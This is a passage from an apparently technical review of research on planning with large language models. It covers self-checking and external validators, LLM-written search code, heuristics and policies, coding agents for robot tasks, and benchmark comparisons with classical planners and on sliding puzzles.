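| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Checker says only "wrong" | Checker names the first error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% |
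| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% |

Self-checking made three of the four scores worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery Blocksworld plans. In ordinary Blocksworld, it accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones.

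Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from letting the model guess many times with a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Their figures support this for three tasks, but not for Blocksworld, where accuracy was 87% when the model was told its first error and 68% when it got 15 fresh attempts with no feedback. The error message from VAL, the plan validator, includes the fact about the state that the model got wrong.

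Later work has weakened the case against self-checking. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Self-checking raised the model's score from 49.8% to 85.5%, or to 89.3% when it checked each plan five times and took a majority vote. With feedback from VAL, an external plan checker, it scored 91.5%.

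Their prompt contained the domain rules and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, look up the preconditions, check them, and write out the resulting state. On problems with three to seven blocks, this raised the model's score from about 56% to 79.5%. Removing the domain rules lowered the score to 74.4%, and also removing the instruction to write out each state lowered it to 64.0%. A bare request to verify the plan gave 57.5%, almost no gain. These results fit the theory that a transformer can track a long series of changes if it writes down the intermediate states.

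*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) likewise describes a prompting method that uses no external verifier but can beat earlier results obtained with one. So the claim that models cannot usefully check their own plans is out of date. An external checker such as VAL still has the advantage that the user at least knows which problems remain unsolved. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiments, the most common error was that Gemini accepted an invalid plan.

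### Trips, meetings and calendars

In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the full loop on four scheduling tasks, with up to ten rounds per problem. Two of the tasks were trip planning, which means ordering visits to several cities using direct flights, and meeting planning, which means seeing as many friends as possible in a day.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
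| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TravelPlanner | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The critics came from the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the loop had a perfect checker. Outside a benchmark, someone has to write the checker, though GPT-4-Turbo could write much of it. After small corrections, its critics performed as well as the originals.

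Even with perfect critics, the loop was weak on the hardest problems. For trips through ten cities, it raised Claude's score from 8 correct answers out of 200 to 15. On TravelPlanner, the loop fell far short of the 93.3% that Hao and colleagues reached with GPT-4 and Z3. Z3 can search systematically through combinations of flights, hotels and dates, while the model in the loop has to come up with a complete combination by itself. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a solver can be far more efficient when one fits the problem. They see the loop as useful for tasks such as space-mission planning, where several specialists can each object to a plan but no single solver covers everything.

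Two changes to the loop raised scores considerably, and both make the model less likely to repeat the same failure. When the program omitted from the next prompt any rooms that a critic had already ruled out, GPT-4o's TravelPlanner score rose from 21.1% to 36.1%. When the researchers asked the smaller GPT-4o-mini for several solutions at a time, its calendar score rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. Gundawar and colleagues also found that a specific objection was more useful than "this time doesn't work", and that one objection worked about as well as a full list.

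### Reasoning models in the loop

Models that reason at length before answering make better guesses, and they also seem to make better use of criticism. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* includes a test of o1-preview in the loop on five hard sets of problems:

| Task | Problems | Alone | In the loop | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, at least 20 steps | 110 | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 |
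| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 55 | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 50 | 64% | 94% | 10 |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 10% | 65% | 10 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 200 | 4% | 15.5% | 4 |

The Blocksworld result is too high for retrying alone to explain. Eight independent attempts, each with a 23.6% chance of success, would solve only about 88% of the problems, and real attempts usually do worse than independent ones. The feedback must have helped the model correct its plans. The smaller o1-mini rose only from 0.9% to 10% in the same loop, so the quality of the model's guesses still limited the result. Valmeekam and colleagues stopped the trip-planning test after four rounds because of the cost, and the score might have risen with more rounds.

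These results are from 2024, and o1-preview is now far behind the best models. More recent work has mostly changed what the checker does. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL's assessment of each plan as the reward signal during training. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) trains a model on plans that VAL has accepted. It also finds that error reports at run time sometimes help repair a nearly correct plan but do not reliably produce plans, which is less encouraging than the o1-preview result.

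*GAVEL* (2026) uses the checker to repair some plans as well. Its program replays each plan on a graph of the world's estimated state. If a robot tries to grasp something out of reach, the program inserts a step to move closer. If the object is in a closed container, it adds steps to go there and open it. It also records the plans it has already considered, to keep repairs from looping. This is a constructive critic of the kind Kambhampati and colleagues proposed. It handles simple state-management failures itself and returns only the faults it can't repair to the language model.

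### The 8-puzzle: when a program keeps the state

If losing track of the state were the main problem, a program that tracked it for the model should prevent most failures. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested this in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* using the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. Each move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. No solvable puzzle needs more than 31 moves.

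Four models received the same 50 random puzzles, ten at each of five difficulty levels. The models could not run code, and each answer was limited to 30 minutes and 64,000 tokens. The first of three prompts contained only the rules. The second added three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The third used the same examples to demonstrate a search guided by each tile's distance from its correct place.

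GPT-5-Thinking did best with the search prompt, solving 30% of the puzzles, compared with 22% with step-by-step examples. The same prompts lowered the scores of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Illegal moves were the main failure for Gemini and for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the four models. A run also ended in failure if the board returned to an earlier position, even though a route with a detour can still reach the goal.

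After a failure, the model got up to three more attempts, starting from the last valid board. Schepanowski and Ling tested giving it no feedback, a description of the error, or that description plus the length of the shortest remaining solution. The fullest feedback raised GPT-5-Thinking's score to 68% with the search prompt, but more feedback lowered its score with the step-by-step prompt. Gemini and GPT-5-mini both peaked at 18% and could reach that with no feedback, so the saved progress and extra attempts probably accounted for most of the improvement. The puzzles that GPT-5-Thinking solved in its best condition took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, when 21 moves would have been enough.

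In the last experiment, a program kept the board. On each call it showed the model the current position, the legal moves and the previous move, and asked for one move. It then made the move and called the model again, up to 50 times. No model solved a single puzzle:

| Model | Best unaided score | Best score with feedback | Score when the program kept the board | Most common ending in that test |
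| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 0% | repeated a board (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 0% | reached 50 moves (68%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 0% | repeated a board (92%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | repeated a board (86%) |

GPT-5-mini made about 47 legal moves per puzzle on average, yet brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places in total.

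### Did one-move calls handicap the models?

The design of the move-by-move test almost certainly lowered GPT-5-Thinking's score, so that score isn't purely a measure of the model's ability to search. Each move was a separate call, and the model could answer only with a single number, so it couldn't carry a planned route from one move to the next. Of its past moves, it saw only the most recent, although returning to any earlier board ended the run. It solved none of the 50 puzzles this way, even with an accurate board at every step, but solved 15 when it wrote out a whole route.

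But the lack of memory doesn't account for all of the errors. A player who found a shortest route on every call and made its first move would solve the puzzle without memory, because each move would bring the goal one step closer. With poor routes, two successive calls can choose opposite moves, and the tile slides back and forth. The prompt showed the models the previous move and told them not to undo it. Without undoing a move, the quickest way back to an earlier board takes 12 moves, in which the gap circles a two-by-two block three times, so any shorter loop broke an instruction the model had enough information to follow. In the example that Schepanowski and Ling print in full, Llama moved tile 1 and then moved it straight back.

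A fairer test would let the model keep its notes and propose several moves at once. Step-by-step simulation with a tool called PyPDDLEngine, covered later, is relevant to the same question. Sliding-puzzle results from late 2026 are a better guide to what current models can do.

The experiment shows that when an external program only keeps track of the state, the model still has to search for a solution. A list of legal moves rules out impossible actions, but it does not show which move leads to the goal or when to go back and try another route. The program in this experiment could already make moves and detect repeated boards. If it had also kept a queue of unexplored boards, as a classical planner does, it could have solved every puzzle without a language model, since the 8-puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions.

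## The view that the model should write the planning program once

Language models are good at writing short programs, such as one that searches for 8-puzzle solutions. In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that the model should write a solver for a whole family of problems, such as all of Blocksworld, while the system is being built. People can then test and maintain the solver, and run it on each new problem without calling the model again.

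With this approach, the model could write a PDDL description, parts of a search program, or a *policy*, which is a program that produces a plan without searching. Guan and colleagues' reusable domain files are an example of the first, so the rest of this section is about the other two.

### Why not call the model during the search?

Several systems from 2023 and 2024 ran a search in which the model proposed the next states and rated them. They include Tree of Thoughts, which did badly in Liu and colleagues' tests, and RAP and LATS, which explore by sampling many paths. Katz and colleagues object that the model may propose a state no legal action can reach, so the search is not sound. Each call is also slow, so the designers limit the search's depth and width, which makes it incomplete. Nothing from these calls carries over to the next problem.

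The same four researchers put numbers on this in 2024. Katz, Kokel and colleagues, in *Thought of Search*, estimated how many model calls each method would need on existing sets of problems, giving every method the same small search limits. The last row shows the calls their own method actually used, averaged over five runs:

| Method | 1,362 Games of 24 | 502 Blocksworld problems | 4,000 logic questions |
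| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt per problem | 1,362 | 502 | 4,000 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 102,000 | 201,000 | 600,000 |
| RAP | 245,000 | 482,000 | 1.44 million |
| LATS | 286,000 | 562,000 | 1.68 million |
| Thought of Search | 2.2 | 3.8 | 2.6 |

Counting calls is a less useful measure of computation for today's reasoning models, which can try and reject many steps within one long answer. The extra computation makes the answer longer instead of adding calls.

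Katz and colleagues also question the loop of proposing and checking, because its supporters do not explain where a sound checker comes from when a task has no formal model. They argue that if a program can verify every step, it may be able to generate the steps too.

### Code for the moves and the goal

A basic search program needs two parts that depend on the problem. The *successor function* lists every state that one action can reach, and the *goal test* recognises a finished state. In Thought of Search, the model writes both in Python. The part of a Blocksworld successor function that handles unstacking could look like this:

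```
for (x, y) in state.on:                  # x lies on y
    if x in state.clear and state.holding is None:
        new = deepcopy(state)
        new.on.remove((x, y))
        new.clear.remove(x)
        new.clear.add(y)
        new.holding = x
        successors.append(new)
```

Ordinary breadth-first search then finds a plan. It tries all one-action plans, then all two-action plans, and so on, so the first one that reaches the goal is also a shortest one.

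GPT-4 wrote the functions, and a person pointed out mistakes until they were correct. A typical mistake was copying the old state incompletely, so changing the new state also changed the old one. All five versions of the finished code solved all 502 Blocksworld problems, taking 0.56 to 9.7 seconds for the whole set. They also solved every solvable Game of 24 and correctly reported that one game had no solution, which repeated guessing cannot show. The full set of 1,362 games took at most 6.83 seconds, about as long as a single GPT-4 call.

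Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the person's feedback with unit tests, which are small checks with known answers. In the Game of 24, where a state is the list of numbers still to be combined, the tests work as follows:

1. The goal test must accept [24] and reject [24, 1].
2. During a trial search, every move must leave exactly one number fewer. This is a partial soundness check, because it catches some illegal moves but not all.
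3. The successor function must produce certain known results, such as [24], [2] and [-2] from [6, 4]. This checks for missing moves.

When a test fails, the model receives the state that caused the failure and a request to explain the mistake and fix it. Each function gets at most ten calls.

With all of these tests, GPT-4o's final code averaged 100% in four of five domains and 93% in Sokoban. It needed between 2.0 and 5.8 calls per domain, roughly as many as GPT-4 had needed with human help. The feedback mattered more for other models. Llama 3.1 405B's first code solved none of the Blocksworld problems, and its final code solved 86%. But these problems have only four or five blocks, and breadth-first search is impractical on large ones, which need a heuristic.

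### Code for the heuristic

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had models write the heuristic for an existing planner. The prompt contained the domain file, two sample problems, and working heuristics for two other domains. They sent the same prompt 25 times per domain, tested the resulting heuristics on training problems, and kept the one that solved the most. The planner then used it in a greedy search, which always explores the state with the lowest heuristic value next.

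The heuristic that DeepSeek R1 wrote for Blocksworld comes down to a few lines:

```
h = 0
for x in blocks named in the goal:
    if x is misplaced:
        h = h + 1 + 2 * (number of blocks above x)
```

At the start of the three-block problem, this gives an estimate of 4. Block A counts for 3 because C is on top of it, and B counts for 1. Of the two possible first actions, picking up B, the first step of the failed four-step plan, leaves the estimate at 4. Unstacking C lowers it to 2, so the search does that first. The estimate of 4 is too low, since the shortest plan has six actions, but it only has to rank the options well.

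The test had 90 problems in each of eight domains, many of them far larger than the training problems. The largest Blocksworld problem had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training. FF and the additive heuristic are standard estimates that work in any domain, while WLF-GPR learns a separate heuristic for each domain from solved problems:

| Heuristic | Planner | Solved, out of 720 |
| --- | --- | --- |
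| FF | Pyperplan (written in Python) | 243 |
| FF | Fast Downward (written in C++) | 295 |
| Additive | Fast Downward | 324 |
| WLF-GPR | Fast Downward | 371 |
| DeepSeek R1's code | Pyperplan | 373 |

Pyperplan is a much slower teaching planner, which makes the last row more impressive. The experiments cost about $7 in total model use. The gains varied by domain. R1's heuristics solved 70 problems in Spanner (collecting tools along a one-way corridor), while each standard heuristic solved 30. In Floortile, they solved only 4, compared with 14 for the additive heuristic. Corrêa and colleagues used plain greedy search throughout, without the extra techniques in full planners such as LAMA, so the table compares heuristics and does not show that R1's code beats the best planners.

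Corrêa and colleagues were partly inspired by *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman, 2025), in which models write heuristics for problems with numerical quantities and for some that are hard to write in PDDL. The rules and the heuristics are both written in Rust, a general programming language. The system often matches the best numerical planners, but it needs the model to write new heuristics for every task, so model use keeps growing with the number of tasks.

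*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) applies Corrêa and colleagues' method to hierarchical planning, in which a planner uses a library of known procedures to break a large task, such as "deliver the package", into smaller ones until only basic actions remain. The researchers collected 20 candidate heuristics per domain from each of nine models. The best ones solved 131 of 139 problems, compared with 134 for PANDA, the strongest existing planner. The generated heuristics explored fewer states on 104 of the 125 problems that both solved. PANDA's lead came from one domain, Robot, where it solved all 20 problems and the generated heuristics ran out of time on eight.

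These results depend a good deal on the prompt, which contained a working heuristic for the same domain and hints from earlier experiments on it. Even so, four of the nine models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, produced no usable heuristic in five of the six domains. Another 72 candidates passed selection and then crashed on every problem. In 60 of them, the code misread the planner's format for states, even though the prompt had explained it. A model that writes code can therefore still make a state error, but it makes the error once, in the code, and a test run can expose it.

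### Code that needs no search

In some domains a simple strategy solves every problem. For Blocksworld, one can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up:

```
def policy(state, goal):
    plan = []
    while some clear block x lies on a block y:
        plan += [unstack x from y, put-down x]
    for each "x on y" in goal, lowest first:
        plan += [pick-up x, stack x on y]
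    return plan
```

On the three-block problem, this returns the six-action plan. The "state" has to include the effects of the actions already in the plan, so the finished program must update its record of the state with each action it adds. The strategy works for any number of blocks, and its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest ones. Researchers call such a program a generalized plan.

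In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 summarise a domain, describe a strategy in English, and implement it in Python. A program then ran the code on training problems and sent errors back to GPT-4. This worked well in five of seven domains. But if the strategy was wrong, GPT-4 could use up all its attempts repairing the code that implemented it.

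*Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* therefore tests the strategy before the model writes any code. The model writes the strategy as pseudocode, then follows the pseudocode itself to solve a few sample problems. VAL checks the resulting plans, and the model traces each error to a line of the pseudocode. In Logistics, the first strategy drove a package to the airport and loaded it onto the plane without first unloading it from the truck. VAL rejected the plan because the package was still in the truck, and the model added the missing step.

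With DeepSeek-V3.2, the method solved 82% of the test problems on average across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one of three runs produced a program that solved every test problem. But some domains, such as Sokoban, have no known simple strategy, so the model's code for them has to include a search or work with one.

### Coding agents and robot tasks

Robots face a harder version of the problem, called task and motion planning. A robot has to choose which objects to move and in what order, and also find exact positions and collision-free movements. These choices affect each other, because where the robot puts one block can determine whether it can reach the next. Merler, Li and colleagues tested whether coding agents could write policies for such tasks in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (September 2026). A coding agent is a language model with tools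 for writing files, running commands and testing its own code.

The study used 28 simulated environments, with tasks such as packing parts onto a rack, tossing objects and sweeping cubes into a drawer. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5, and Codex with either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. Each agent got a description of the task and could experiment in the simulator, but did not see its source code. Each agent had $20 of model use to write one program. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on 100 new problems, with a limit of 60 seconds each. They repeated this five times for every environment and method.

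For 16 of the environments, there were already planners with hand-written rules, movement skills and methods for choosing positions. The study also included LLMGenPlan, a version of Silver and colleagues' method in which Opus 5 reads the simulator's source code and receives fixed error reports, but cannot run anything itself. "One attempt" is the first program from that method. The table gives average success rates, some of them calculated from the study's results for each environment:

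| Method | 16 environments with a planner | All 28 environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-engineered planners | 47% | – |
| Opus 5, one attempt | 10% | 7% |
| LLMGenPlan with Opus 5 | 36% | 28% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 82% | 74% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 86% |

Astra's programs beat the planner in 15 of the 16 environments, Opus's in 12 and Sol's in 9. The programs were also much faster. In the 14 environments where the researchers could vary the number of objects, Astra's programs averaged 0.5 seconds of computing time per problem and Opus's averaged 2.1, while the planners averaged 29. Adding objects slowed the planners and made them fail more often, but affected the programs much less.

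LLMGenPlan scored 28% and Claude Code 74%, although both used Opus 5 with the same budget and LLMGenPlan also had the source code. The gap suggests that being able to run experiments matters a great deal, but part of it is probably because LLMGenPlan ran with the model's extended reasoning switched off.

According to the logs, an Opus agent used experiments to correct its model of the robot's arm in an environment where the simulator reported the positions of objects but not of the robot's hand. The agent had the robot hold a cube, moved the arm into different positions, and used the cube's location to correct the model. This reduced the average error from 38.9 millimetres to 1.8. In another environment, the robot had to fetch a block from behind obstacles. One Sol program's success rate rose from 15% to 56% when the agent added a fallback of fetching a free block from a distant table. The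 final version solved all 80 problems that had a free block, but only 3 of the 20 that did not.

The agents did worst in three-dimensional environments with realistic physics, where Astra averaged 65% and Opus 45%. Sweeping or pouring many small objects was especially hard. Results also varied between runs. Opus's five programs for a shelf-stacking task ranged from 0% to 100%. When the agents had the source code, Opus's average over all 28 environments rose to 84% and Astra's to 95%, partly because they no longer had to guess the exact goal from rewards and images. Merler and colleagues cannot rule out that the models had seen benchmark code in training, although in the logs, the agents built up their programs through trial and revision.

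### What happens when the code is wrong

The damage depends on which part of the program the mistake is in:

| Mistake | Can the program return an invalid plan? | Can it miss a plan that exists? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heuristic gives poor estimates | No | Only by running out of time or memory |
| Successor function leaves out a legal move | No | Yes |
| Successor function allows an illegal move | Yes | Yes, if it reaches a false solution first |
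| Policy follows a wrong strategy | Yes | Yes |

A heuristic sets the order in which the planner explores states. The planner still works out the legal moves from the domain file and checks the goal itself, so even a bad heuristic cannot make it return an invalid plan. A heuristic can make the planner miss a plan if it gives a solvable state an infinite estimate, because the planner may discard that state. Corrêa and colleagues included a rule against this in the prompt's checklist. A successor function defines the moves, so a mistake there changes the problem being solved. A policy chooses actions without a search that could compensate for a bad decision.

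Cao and colleagues found that three models wrote Blocksworld code for unstacking a block without checking that the hand was empty. If the hand already held a block, the new one replaced it and the old one disappeared from the state. The program was supposed to prevent this kind of state-management failure, and the error would affect every problem in which the search reached such a state.

Tests do not catch every mistake of this kind. In Sokoban, Llama 3.1 70B wrote code that let the player push one stone onto another. The code passed the unit tests when the partial soundness check was off, so the model got no further feedback, and every final answer was wrong. Merler and colleagues saw a similar failure in a sorting task, where Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in the list, which worked with four cubes but failed on every problem with twenty. Cao and colleagues state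 that passing all the tests guarantees neither soundness nor completeness.

They therefore checked every final solution separately, using VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban. This catches invalid plans but can't recover plans that the search missed. VAL also needs a PDDL description, and a classical planner could have generated the moves from that description. The method is most useful for tasks that have no formal description, but those tasks need another independent check, such as the short programs that serve as critics in Kambhampati and colleagues' loop.

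A stronger answer is to prove the program correct. Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The model then had to prove this statement about its own policy:

```
for every starting state s and goal g:
    if (s, g) is a valid problem, then
        every action in policy(s, g) is possible when taken, and
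        the final state satisfies g
```

It succeeded in 12 of 13 domains. Lean's small proof checker verifies each proof, so nobody has to trust the model or rely on sample problems. In the earlier work on policies, researchers had to check the programs by hand to establish the same thing.

A person still has to define what counts as a valid problem. In Spanner, the domain file allows any connections between locations, but the standard problems all use a one-way corridor. The proof covers only problems that meet the stated conditions, so if these are too narrow, it may not apply to the problem at hand, and if they are loose enough to allow unsolvable problems, no proof exists. Like a planner's guarantee, the proof also assumes that the PDDL rules are correct.

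### Where the approach runs out

Katz and colleagues list several limits of their position. Existing systems assume that someone already knows which facts belong in the state. In Thought of Search, a person chose the state's format, and in the work on heuristics it came from PDDL. For a task such as navigating a website, it is not obvious what the state should contain, and current models have trouble working it out.

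Most of these systems also assume that all the relevant information is available before the program starts. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, a program may have to call the payment app and read the reply to determine whether a payment is possible. Katz and colleagues think policies are the most promising approach for such cases, because ordinary code can request information, act on it and request more. A successor function or a PDDL file does not easily allow this.

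Katz and colleagues' last complaint is that the automated version of Thought of Search accepts each code fix the model offers, without comparing it with alternatives or going back to an earlier version. They would prefer a systematic search over many candidate programs. Coding agents already have more freedom, since they choose their own tests and can return to earlier code. However, the robot study did not relax the other two assumptions. Its simulator gave every program a complete list of the objects and their properties at each step.

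## The view that strong models can now plan unaided

Using a model to translate, guess or write programs makes most sense if it cannot be trusted to write the plan itself. Corrêa and colleagues, who also had models write heuristics, argue that the strongest models can now be trusted to do so. They compared language models with planners on the kind of problems planners are built to solve, and extended the comparison to newer models in 2026.

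### Language models against competition planners

The International Planning Competition tests planners on problems they have not seen before. Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, to reduce the risk that the solutions were in a model's training data. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, whereas those in PlanBench, a common test set for language models, have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

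Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task, no tools, and its provider's default output limit. VAL checked every plan. The planners ran on a single processor core, with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu won the competition's satisficing track in 2023, and DecStar won the track that rewards speed. LAMA is an older planner that many studies use as a baseline.

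Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks, more than any of the planners. DecStar solved 227. Within the GPT family, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The last column below shows what happened when the researchers replaced every name in the PDDL files with a random string:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
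| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator) | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
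| Total | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same short routine many times. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these two domains, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. Across the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. The gap is widest in Rovers, where Gemini solved about half as many tasks as either planner in the table.

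A lead of 11 tasks is also small for a single run. Random names should not make a task easier, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks with them, Gemini 3 Pro four more Blocksworld tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten more Spanner tasks. A model's score evidently varies by several tasks per domain by chance, so Maidu could come out ahead in a second run. The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is far too large to be due to chance.

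The random names were meant to test whether the models reason about the rules or rely on familiar words. With these names, GPT-5 solved 152 tasks instead of 205 and DeepSeek R1 solved 93 instead of 157, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a disguised domain from the structure of the rules, for example identifying Sokoban as a box-pushing puzzle. It did so in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. Its net loss was seven tasks in each group of four, so recognising the domain does not explain why its score fell so little.

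### What the competition results show about state tracking

Corrêa and colleagues do not break down the failed plans by cause, but the domains give some clues. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, a guide to evaluating planning with language models, that finding some Blocksworld plan is computationally easy, while finding a shortest one is NP-complete. Gemini often moved every block onto the table first, which needs almost no search. But a plan of several hundred steps can still fail if the model loses track of a single fact, so its 34 solved Blocksworld tasks are good evidence that it tracked state accurately.

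Miconic needs little search either, because the elevator can carry passengers one at a time, using at most four actions for each. GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps, the longest in the study. Yet the planners solved all 45 tasks and Gemini missed nine. The tasks had up to 470 passengers, and Gemini may have lost track of who had already travelled. Or it may have run out of reasoning tokens, since it reached its limit of 65,536 on some tasks. In Sokoban, which has no such simple strategy, the planners' advantage probably comes from search.

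"Unaided" also needs qualifying, because the models started from PDDL files in which someone had already written down the rules, the objects and the goal. The study shows that a strong model can do the planner's job, but leaves open whether the formal description is still necessary. The models also depended on VAL to identify the valid plans. Katz and colleagues accept unsound methods like these only when a sound validator checks the output.

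Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 are no longer the strongest models available. Newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 seem to have no published results on these 360 tasks, but a study of sliding puzzles tested several of the newer models.

### 8,400 sliding-puzzle plans

In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (October 2026), Cheng and Ling tested seven models on a four-by-four version of the puzzle that Schepanowski and Ling had used a year earlier. Up to three cells on each board were blocked. Each model saw the starting board and the goal, and had to return a complete, shortest-possible list of moves in a single answer, without tools or feedback.

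The main set had 320 boards whose shortest solutions took 10, 20, 30 or 40 moves. A harder set had 80 boards with two or three blocked cells, and shortest solutions of 50 or 60 moves. With three attempts per board, the seven models wrote 8,400 plans. A program replayed each one and measured three things:

- *legality*, the share of plans in which every move is possible
- *coordination*, the share of those legal plans that end at the goal
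- *economy*, the shortest possible length divided by the plan's length, averaged over the plans that reach the goal

The overall score is the product of the three. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this is 0.983 × 0.850 × 0.558 = 0.466. In the table of main-set results below, the third column counts goals reached out of all plans, and the last two cover only plans that reached the goal. The paper gives no version number for Astra, which is presumably GPT-6 Astra.

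| Model | Fully legal | Reached the goal | Shortest possible | Economy | Average extra moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra | 100% | 100% | 26.7% | 0.830 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 24.0% | 0.807 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 10.1% | 0.745 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 83.5% | 0% | 0.558 | 28.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.2% | 84.2% | 0% | 0.541 | 30.5 |
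| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.2% | 60.0% | 0% | 0.629 | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.6% | 56.0% | 0.8% | 0.615 | 19.8 |

Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 also reached the goal every time on the harder set, but with much longer detours. On these boards, which needed 50 or 60 moves, Astra's plans averaged 71 extra moves, Fable's 80 and Opus's 99. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 solved about two thirds of the harder boards, and Luna and Haiku solved 10% to 12%.

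Luna and Haiku are weaker models than Sol and Sonnet but score better on economy. This is partly because they succeeded more often on short boards, where there is less to waste, though they were also more economical at each length. Figures that cover only successful plans can therefore make a weak model look better than it is.

The best models have improved greatly since 2025. GPT-5-Thinking solved at most 30% of the three-by-three puzzles before receiving feedback. However, the boards in the two studies are not equally hard.

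### Why legal moves prove little, and finished puzzles a lot

The legality of a move depends only on where the gap is and on the edges and blocked cells around it, so a model can lose track of every numbered tile and still write only legal moves. It would then stop at a board that it wrongly treats as solved. The rarity of illegal moves therefore does not show that the weaker models keep track of the state. Haiku produced 33 illegal plans and 389 legal ones that missed the goal, which fits this explanation. The results would also fit a model that gave up partway, and Cheng and Ling do not try to separate the two explanations.

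Reaching the goal is a much stricter test. "Up" moves whichever tile is above the gap, so the effect of each move depends on all the moves before it, as with the swapped balls. Judging from the average lengths, Astra's 1,200 plans contained about 62,000 moves, and every plan ended at the goal. If errors were independent, this would put the rate of uncorrected errors below roughly one in 20,000 moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step would fail on about one in eight plans of 126 moves, the average length of Astra's plans on the harder set.

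That rate applies to finished plans. Astra may have made and corrected many mistakes while reasoning, and Cheng and Ling give no figures for how long the models reasoned.

### The boards leave out one kind of difficulty

Cheng and Ling needed boards with a proven shortest solution length so they could measure how much longer a plan was. They first added up the number of steps between each tile and its goal cell. Each move shifts one tile by one cell, so it can lower this total by at most one. A board with a total of 40 therefore needs at least 40 moves.

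A program then built each board backwards from the solved position, making only moves that raised the total by one. Playing 40 such moves in reverse solves the board, and no shorter solution is possible.

This method leaves out boards that can only be solved by temporarily moving a tile away from its goal. If tiles 1 and 2 have swapped places in the top row, for example, one of them has to leave the row to let the other pass. Such boards are common in ordinary sliding puzzles, so the perfect scores may not carry over to random boards.

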